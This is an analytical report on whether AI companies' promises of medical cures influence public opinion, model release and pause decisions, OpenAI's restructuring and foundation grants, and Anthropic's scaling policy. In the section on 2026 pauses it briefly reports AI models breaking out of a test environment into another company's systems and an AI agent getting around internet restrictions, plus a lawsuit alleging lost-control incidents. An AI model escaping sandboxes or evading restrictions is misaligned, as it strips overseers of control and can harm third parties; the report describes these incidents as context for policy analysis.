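Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll on May 9–11, 71% said too fast and 2% said too slow.

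*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The figures add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. People with no opinion often pick an answer when pressed, which may explain part of the higher share for "too slow". The majority for "too fast" is about the same either way.

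None of these questions about pace mentions a cure, so a developer could fairly object that people would answer differently with cancer in mind. Annenberg's spring survey provides an indirect check, because the same people answered questions about both medical research and regulation.

| Group | Expect AI to be good for medical research | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
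| All adults | 57% | 65% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 67% |
| Light users | 52% | 70% |
| Heavy users | 72% | 60% |
| Democrats | 57% | 77% |
| Republicans | 57% | 53% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 73% |

There is little sign in these results that hope for medical progress makes people want less regulation. Heavy users are more than twice as hopeful as non-users, but only seven percentage points less likely to say the government has done too little. The oldest group is much more hopeful than the youngest and wants regulation at least as much. Democrats and Republicans are equally hopeful, yet they differ by 24 points on regulation. Some of the groups have only about 200 people, so small differences mean little, and the groups differ in many other ways that could affect their views.

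At least 22% of adults must both expect AI to help medical research and think the government has regulated AI too little, because the shares holding each view, 57% and 65%, add up to 122%. The true share is probably higher, since 22% assumes the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on September 16–18. Most people thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted AI to slow down, though very few wanted to stop it completely.

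Support for restraint looks stronger when the proposal mentions only safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in its development "until safety is proven". This need not conflict with the CBS result, since people can support a conditional pause and still oppose a permanent stop. The condition would be hard to meet because nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligence is safe, and some supporters might change their minds if they expected the pause to last 20 years.

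Many Americans seem to accept that AI can help medicine, but not that it must come soon. They also doubt that the developers should be in charge. CBS News reported that people tended not to believe AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI, the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. These questions are about control, and someone might trust Anthropic to find a cancer drug without wanting it to decide how fast AI advances.

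All of these polls are American. People in countries with few doctors or more deaths from infectious disease might weigh faster medical progress against the risks differently.

### Whether the promise persuades anyone

A search found no experiment that directly tests whether AI developers' promises, such as curing cancer, increase public support for faster release or lighter regulation, though one may exist. Such an experiment would show a promise to randomly chosen participants and compare their answers with those of the other participants.

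*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the closest design. Participants compare two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, choose one, and rate their support for each. The proposals vary in whether they aim to protect people from AI harms or strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms draw them up, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Because the combinations vary at random, researchers can work out how much each feature changes support. But "technological innovation" is a much less moving aim than saving a parent from cancer, so the experiment can't show how a promised cure would affect support. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines don't show this either.

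Surveys without random assignment are a poor substitute for experiments. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict which others, to compare people who see AI mainly as an opportunity with those who see it mainly as a risk. Among the optimists, support for regulation depended largely on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. This is evidence against the idea that optimists oppose rules on principle, but it doesn't show how a worried person's support for regulation would change if a company persuaded them to become an optimist.

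A simple survey experiment could directly test whether these promises change people's views on deployment. One group could read a developer's promise to cure cancer, another a warning about losing control of AI, a third both, and a fourth neither. Everyone would then say whether a company should release a new model now or test it for another year. Researchers would need about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 59% in support for waiting. They could also vary whether a chief executive or a cancer specialist makes the promise, to separate the appeal of the cure from distrust of the company.

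Even a large effect on the public would not show what influenced a developer. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They may have been responding to public opinion, but they could also have been worried about safety or about what their rivals would do. Medical research was the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which more people expected good than harm. A company might therefore talk about curing disease because it wanted to be liked, but it might also sincerely mean to cure it.

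## Cases: decisions to release, restrict or pause models

A company that talks about curing disease to win approval can sound the same as one that means it. But the two should act differently when following the mission requires a sacrifice.

### Reasons and justifications

If a company would have released the same model on the same day without its mission, the mission was a justification for the release rather than a reason for it, even if its executives sincerely believed in it.

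We can't observe what a company would have decided without its mission, but some evidence can help show whether the mission influenced the decision. A reason given at the time is stronger evidence than one given months later, which may be a response to critics. A reason is also more informative if it favours the decision over the opposite one, which "to benefit humanity" does not. It also matters whether the decision lost the company money or part of its lead over rivals. Comparing the company with a rival that has a similar mission, or with itself at a time when its commercial interests were different, can partly separate the mission's influence from that of commercial interests.

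AI developers' broad missions cover safety as well as cures. A company that holds back a model for fear of hackers may well be following its mission to benefit humanity, but that isn't evidence that the hope of curing cancer affected the decision.

### OpenAI's gradual releases

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models early is that society needs time to adjust. Altman's February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond" argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because people and governments can get used to each system before a stronger one arrives. On this view, releasing a model is a safety measure, though OpenAI also has a financial interest in the argument because it earns money from its releases.

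In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. AI researchers normally published their models, and some suspected a publicity stunt. But without the concern about misuse written into its Charter, OpenAI would probably have published the full model at once, so the safety part of its mission seems to have made a difference. The delay seems to have cost the company little, since it had almost nothing to sell.

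The release of ChatGPT is harder to attribute to the mission. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried it out partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic had trained a chatbot, the first version of Claude, in 2022 but kept it for safety research and released it to the public only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. Two companies with similar missions and technology thus made opposite choices within months of each other. OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT at about the same time without its mission, so gradual release looks like a justification for the decision rather than the reason for it, though it may still be a good policy.

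OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI would be a much better test, because OpenAI would have to give up so much to keep it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks it more likely than not that an AI will be able to build a better version of itself unaided by the end of 2028. If OpenAI agreed with Clark and counted such a system as AGI, the promise, which has a two-year trigger, would soon take effect. But at the end of November 2026, OpenAI argued that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

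### AlphaFold 3 and the drug company next door

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, although the journal normally expects it. Unlike AlphaFold 2, the model could predict how proteins fit together with many other kinds of molecule, including possible drugs. Scientists could use it free on a website, but only for a limited number of predictions a day and not with new drug molecules of their own. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. Google DeepMind soon promised to give academic researchers the code within six months. It did so that November but still prohibited commercial use.

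Google DeepMind had consulted outside experts about biological dangers. But Pushmeet Kohli, who led its scientific work, also gave *Nature* a commercial reason: the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue drug discovery. His openness makes this case easier to judge than most. Google DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, a few months before Alphabet announced Isomorphic. The mission stayed much the same between the two releases, but by the second, Alphabet had a drug business to protect.

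Drug companies develop most new medicines, so excluding them was odd if the aim was to cure diseases as soon as possible. The restriction makes more sense if one believes that Isomorphic should develop the cures, which is the last step of the mission argument. Alphabet could say that Isomorphic's profits will pay for more research, but a company that cared only about profit would have imposed the same restriction.

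The mission may better explain why Google DeepMind shared anything with scientists at all. A purely commercial owner might have kept the model secret, as drug companies often do with their own software. But Google DeepMind also wanted the prestige of a *Nature* paper and the goodwill of scientists. By autumn, other groups had begun to release similar models, so withholding the code offered less protection than it had in May.

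### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but offered it only to a group of technology companies in a programme called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to fix their own software first. It published a 244-page document describing the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model it was not releasing commercially.

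Anthropic stated this reason for restriction at the time, though its wider mission favoured release. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic said it eventually aimed to deploy such models at scale, partly for "the myriad other benefits" they would bring. Those benefits had to wait for better safeguards. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

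Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview was also a product. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that approved organisations could use the model through Amazon's cloud service, with priority for companies whose software hundreds of millions of people depend on. Such companies are desirable customers for a software company. Anthropic also had reason to fear blame, and perhaps lawsuits, if criminals used its model in a wave of computer break-ins.

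The government imposed some later restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls temporarily stopped access to the next version, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved. Because the law required this pause, it is not evidence that the company's mission influenced its deployment decisions.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, this was a substantial sacrifice, since a lead is very valuable in this industry. But he said so months later, and outsiders have no figures to check it against.

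OpenAI had a weaker reputation for caution but has also released models to selected partners first, so the danger Mythos posed may explain much of Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Without its safety mission, Anthropic would probably still have limited access at the start but opened it sooner. Mythos is therefore fairly good evidence that concern for safety changed the timing of a release. The promise of cures was a reason to release the model earlier, so the delay is not evidence that this promise affected the timing.

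### The promise to hold models back

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped the unconditional promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bases its reasoning on a collective action problem that no company can solve alone. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models or "advance the public benefit". Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario had not yet happened.

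The company now has to explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It may use a *marginal risk* argument, which compares the danger its models add with the danger that other companies' models would pose anyway. If it relies on this argument when the overall danger is high, it must list the benefits of going ahead, "including considerations related to our mission". When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

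This is the most direct link between a mission and deployment decisions in any of these cases, and the mission is a reason to deploy. The marginal argument has a well-known weakness. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk only from 5% to 4%, or not at all if its customers went to a rival. If all five go ahead for that reason, the risk stays at 5%.

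Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all its competitors with such models have shown strong safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions are hard to establish from outside the competing companies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in QOSHE's *The AI Industry’s Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (2026). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company alone might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards.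 It said the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had come at a reasonable cost.

So Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it before that changed. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change before it needed the exemption. It also said it had rejected the option of keeping the promise in name by defining the higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet. A later revision, in April, let the Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports.

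A company without a safety mission would probably never have made the promise in 2023, so the mission helps explain why the promise was made. Whether the mission also explains why the promise ended is much less clear, because a company without that mission would have dropped it too under the same competitive pressure. Public benefit was a stated justification for the revision and may also have been an actual reason for it.

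Anthropic was holding Mythos back in the same month that it withdrew the promise. Evidently it could exercise restraint without a binding rule, but the lack of one also leaves it freer to abandon that restraint.

### Three pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, and Anthropic then delayed *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
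|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | All training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | The start of pretraining for a new model |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | A security incident, and signs that a coming model had critical hacking ability | An AI agent got around internet restrictions | Better security and alignment, with no particular incident |

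The August pause was a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended.

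OpenAI cited its mission in that statement to explain why alignment research matters, but did not mention disease. A company with no mission would also have stopped to investigate if its product had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had another practical reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

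In September, OpenAI did more than repairing the fault required. After stopping the affected training run, it also paused the rest of its work on its strongest models and said it would never resume training the model involved (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes its statement). The company later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had accepted this without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards. It has also admitted that its releases are slower because it now requires evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. These decisions suggest a real concern for safety but, again, not an effort to cure disease.

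California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit came too late to have caused either pause, though OpenAI may already have feared being sued.

Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By the end of November, Anthropic was the one delaying. Neither company had changed its mission in those three months, so the changes in their positions must have come from what they had learned or from the pressures on them.

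Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

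Tech Trenches, a newsletter that is scornful of the whole exercise, also asks how anyone outside the company could know that the pause had happened, since nobody else had seen the original date. But it found some evidence in Anthropic's favour in the company's October filing for investors, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed the effect of safety work on competitiveness among the risks. A false statement there would have legal consequences, so the filing is better evidence of the delay than an essay is, but it doesn't show the reason for the delay.

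### Whether missions excuse haste

Critics of the developers argue that a large enough promise makes any delay look harmful, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to wait, as Barkett observed of the 2024 essays. A company can then use the promise to argue for any release, but the argument is too general to justify a particular one, because it would apply equally to a model that designs proteins and to one that writes advertisements.

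In a related criticism, The New Republic argues that modern technological culture treats speed as proof of legitimacy. It compares AI executives to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who explains every disaster as part of the best of all possible worlds. Technologists, it argues, similarly present disruption and inequality as necessary for a better future. The magazine notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI, and calls the essay a pitch to investors. The timing is suggestive, but a company that often raises money will usually have published something shortly beforehand.

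Altman has said that AI leaders come to trust only themselves to build the technology. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, says the same in QOSHE, but adds that these leaders are "not comporting themselves with the gravity of this horrible situation".

Amodei's essays support the critics to some extent, because they use the promise of cures as an argument against stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands the technology to authoritarian governments. In the sequel, from November, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of those benefits.

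But both essays argue for going more slowly. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He has a personal reason to think that people die when cures are delayed, yet he asks for another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The same mission can therefore support restraint if the developer believes that the danger is real and that extra time would reduce it.

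The critics can reply that Anthropic's restraint has had little effect on its product releases. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before it went public. Anthropic did delay a training run, and it held back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei had said plainly that pacing would not mean a halt, so the releases are consistent with his essay, but they limit how much he can claim to have given up.

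Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not, and adds that circumstances sometimes force a company's decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

In the decisions described here, companies mostly explained the timing by security, competition or the need to learn from users. If the promise of cures regularly drove releases, they would probably have cited it when they set the dates. Cures appear in the essays, as a reason for the company to exist and for AI development to continue. The critics may therefore be right about the effect of missions on the industry as a whole, but there is little evidence that a mission has hurried any one release.

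### When the same model serves cures and weapons

Holding back a useful tool can also hurt people. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, programmers outside the trusted group could not use it to find flaws in their own software. Drug companies other than Isomorphic could not use AlphaFold 3. Any people harmed are hard to identify, because nobody knows which patients would have received a drug sooner.

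The conflict is sharpest in biology. Anthropic, for example, blocked life-science work in its most capable model for fear that it could help people make weapons. The company now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to life scientists it has vetted, and sells the public a version of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit answers in risky areas.

The evidence on the danger is unclear. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish. The company chose to apply the safeguards anyway.

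On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version, Fable, scored 74.6% and the restricted one, Mythos, scored 75.3%, so on that test the safeguards barely reduced the performance available to ordinary scientists. They may reduce it more in protein design, where Anthropic gives a score of 85.1% for Mythos and none for Fable. Anthropic says it shows separate scores for Mythos where Fable's safeguards intervene.

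Vetting shifts some of the burden to scientists, who must prove their good intentions. This is presumably easier for a well-known institute than for a small laboratory in a poor country. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, which a company with a secret drug project may not want. But the block lasted only months, so even a project that could not start without the model would have lost no more time than that.

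The aim of curing disease may have influenced the access rules more than it influenced any other decision here. Fear of weapons explains the block, but not why Anthropic built a way around it for biologists. The company might have done so to help cure diseases, because drug companies pay well, or both. It charges for the restricted model, and would probably have wanted drug companies as customers even without its mission. The mission may have helped to decide who gets access and how soon, but the commercial motive favored the same decision.

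### What outsiders cannot see

The best evidence would be internal records from before each decision, showing which arguments changed people's minds. Such records rarely become public unless a lawsuit forces their release, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did. Public statements are a poor substitute because lawyers and press officers help write them and executives may not know their own motives.

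Outside assessors now have more access, but with limits. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of four groups working inside OpenAI, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, so it may learn little about why executives chose a release date. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not supervising the company as closely as intended, but concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

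Famous decisions are also a biased sample. A company is more likely to announce a pause than a decision not to pause, and hundreds of routine releases happen without anyone asking about the mission. A writer could make missions look meaningless by choosing ChatGPT and the withdrawn promise, or influential by choosing GPT-2 and Mythos. Even half a dozen fairly chosen cases cannot show how often missions affect decisions.

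Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company promises to show its regular staff in full, could eventually provide better evidence. If a report estimated how many months sooner a particular treatment would arrive if a model were released, and the company released or withheld the model on that basis, outsiders could later compare the estimate made at the time with what happened.

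## Cases: fundraising, company control and lobbying

Outsiders can learn more about how a developer raises money and who controls it than about how it chose a release date, because it has to file documents with tax authorities, state officials and stock-market regulators. These funding and control arrangements also outlast any one release, since whoever controls the company will decide about its next model. A mission can help justify them by supporting the last step of the mission argument, that this particular developer should have the money and power to build the AI.

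### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research and capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The nonprofit's own activity then shrank, with yearly expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

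In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that the mission needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain point out that this plan would have left a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for about a year, and the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

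The deal closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

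OpenAI had cited its mission first as a reason to end the nonprofit's control and then as a reason to keep it. A reason that supports both plans can't explain why the company chose one of them. Pressure from the attorneys general explains the choice much better, but their power over OpenAI also came from its mission, because OpenAI was a charity and they could go to court to enforce its stated purpose.

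The deal also removed the caps on investors' returns. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays its owners a total of V, and the caps would have let investors take at most C. In a simplified version of the old arrangement, the nonprofit received everything above C. It now receives 26% of V from the first dollar. The old terms were better for the charity only if

V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > 1.35 × C

Outsiders don't know what the caps added up to. Suppose the total was $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out a total of $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years, which would make up some of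 the difference.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. How fair the comparison is depends on how much AGI earns. The charity did well if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary large software company, but if AGI produces anything like the wealth Altman expects, the charity gave up most of its share of that wealth in the future its mission describes.

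### What the nonprofit controls

Special voting rights let the Foundation appoint and replace the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. Delaware's attorney general also obtained several safety promises in return for not objecting to the deal, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General (2025) required the same rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.

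Under this rule, a director who wants to release a risky model may not argue on safety questions that it will make money, but may argue that it will bring cures sooner, because benefiting humanity is the mission. This is one of the few arguments for release that the rule still allows on those questions.

The committee's veto gives it real formal power, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* doubted how effective the safeguards would be. The main reason for doubt is the overlap between the two boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time of the deal, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.

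Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats. Weissman's wording is slightly too strong, given this attempt, but its failure supports his conclusion.

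The Foundation's wealth gives it another reason not to use the veto. Its stake in OpenAI is almost everything it owns, so if halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, more than half of what it has promised to spend on disease and AI safety. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI presents this link as an advantage because the charity can give more away as the company grows. The link does have that benefit, but it also creates a conflict of interest, which is worst when a dangerous model is also very profitable.

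### What the Foundation has promised and paid

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from the dangers of AI. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across those two programmes and others for jobs and communities. Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* reported that Altman described cures as perhaps the most important way to improve the quality of life in the long term.

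This would be an enormous change. OpenAI's nonprofit had a total income of $691,271 in 2024, according to its tax return. It granted $7.6 million that year, so the new plan is about 130 times as large. The main announcements so far are these:

| When announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 American community organisations |
| By June 2026 | $9.5 million | Health and local journalism |
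| Spring 2026 | $100 million | Disease research, mostly on Alzheimer's |
| By June 2026 | Over $130 million | AI resilience |
| By June 2026 | $250 million | Helping people through economic change |
| September 2026 | Over $125 million | Public health data |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 American nonprofits |

The announcements add up to about $665 million, excluding the December grants, which came before the plan. That is two-thirds of the promised $1 billion after a little over eight months, so the Foundation is roughly on schedule as measured by announcements. About a third of the $665 million is for disease research and data.

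The amount actually paid is harder to establish. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported in June that the resilience grants were not yet final and none of that money had been paid. Research grants are often paid in instalments over several years, so even a signed agreement reveals little about how much has been paid. The Foundation's 2026 tax return, due next year, should show the amount it paid that year.

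The first-year budget of $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's $130 billion in assets. At that rate, it would need 25 years to meet its commitment. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion for the Foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its taxes as a public charity, to which that rule does not apply. It also owns shares that it cannot sell on a stock market, and a new organisation giving away $6.5 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it. These are good reasons for starting small, but they will weaken once the company is listed.

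The medical grants themselves look sensible. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one project to test how well AI can predict how a drug spreads through the body, and another to publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep secret. The largest award the Foundation has announced under this programme may be a $40 million grant to the University of North Carolina, which ABC7 reported in September (*OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). The university will use it to collect data from hundreds of tumours so that other researchers can design better personalised cancer vaccines.

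Some of the smaller grants also fund treatments. One went to Every Cure, a nonprofit that uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases to look for new uses, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Under the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients can use any company's AI tools, or none, so the community grants do not appear to be a way of buying customers.

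A purely commercial company might give something to cancer research for its reputation, but it would hardly give a quarter of its shares to a charity. OpenAI's mission matters to the $25 billion promise because it is the reason the charity exists. Yet OpenAI announced the promise on the day it completed a restructuring that needed the consent of two attorneys general, so the promise was useful to the company whatever its motives. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, also warned in the WTOP report against judging the mission by the accounts alone, because whether the product serves humanity matters just as much.

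### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity for profit, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on May 18, 2026 (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

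Musk's first claim required any harm to him to have occurred after August 2021, and the cut-off dates for his other two claims were in November 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury found that any harm had occurred before those dates. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

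OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever, and argued that advanced AI costs too much for a charity. It also said that Musk sued because he could not control the company himself. In 2018, Musk had proposed taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

The dispute made public some of the internal records that are missing for most release decisions. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would give him a way to become the dictator. In the same message, he said Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

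These people were arguing in private, years before there was a public offering to promote, and they treated the mission as a reason for and against particular structures, which is better evidence of sincerity than any press release. But each of them could use the mission against the others, and whoever won the argument would run the company. Brockman said at the trial that his stake was now worth about $30 billion, more than the Foundation has promised to spend on disease and AI resilience together. That gain doesn't prove he was insincere in 2017, but it makes his view of what the mission requires harder to trust.

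### Ten gigawatts

Altman made the most direct appeal for resources in the name of a cure in a September 2025 essay. He argued that 10 gigawatts of computing capacity might be enough to either cure cancer or tutor every student, and that more should be built because nobody wants to choose between the two.

The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan for data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as they were built. The essay's 10-gigawatt figure therefore probably has nothing to do with cancer. The essay looks much more like an attempt to explain the deal in terms of what people want from AI than like a medical estimate.

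OpenAI's own charity sees a shortage of biological data rather than computing power. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to come from combining new models with more observations of living things. A data centre can't measure how a patient's immune system reacts to a tumour. The two views are compatible, because more computing could still help researchers use such measurements once they have them. But Altman's example didn't mention that the data were missing.

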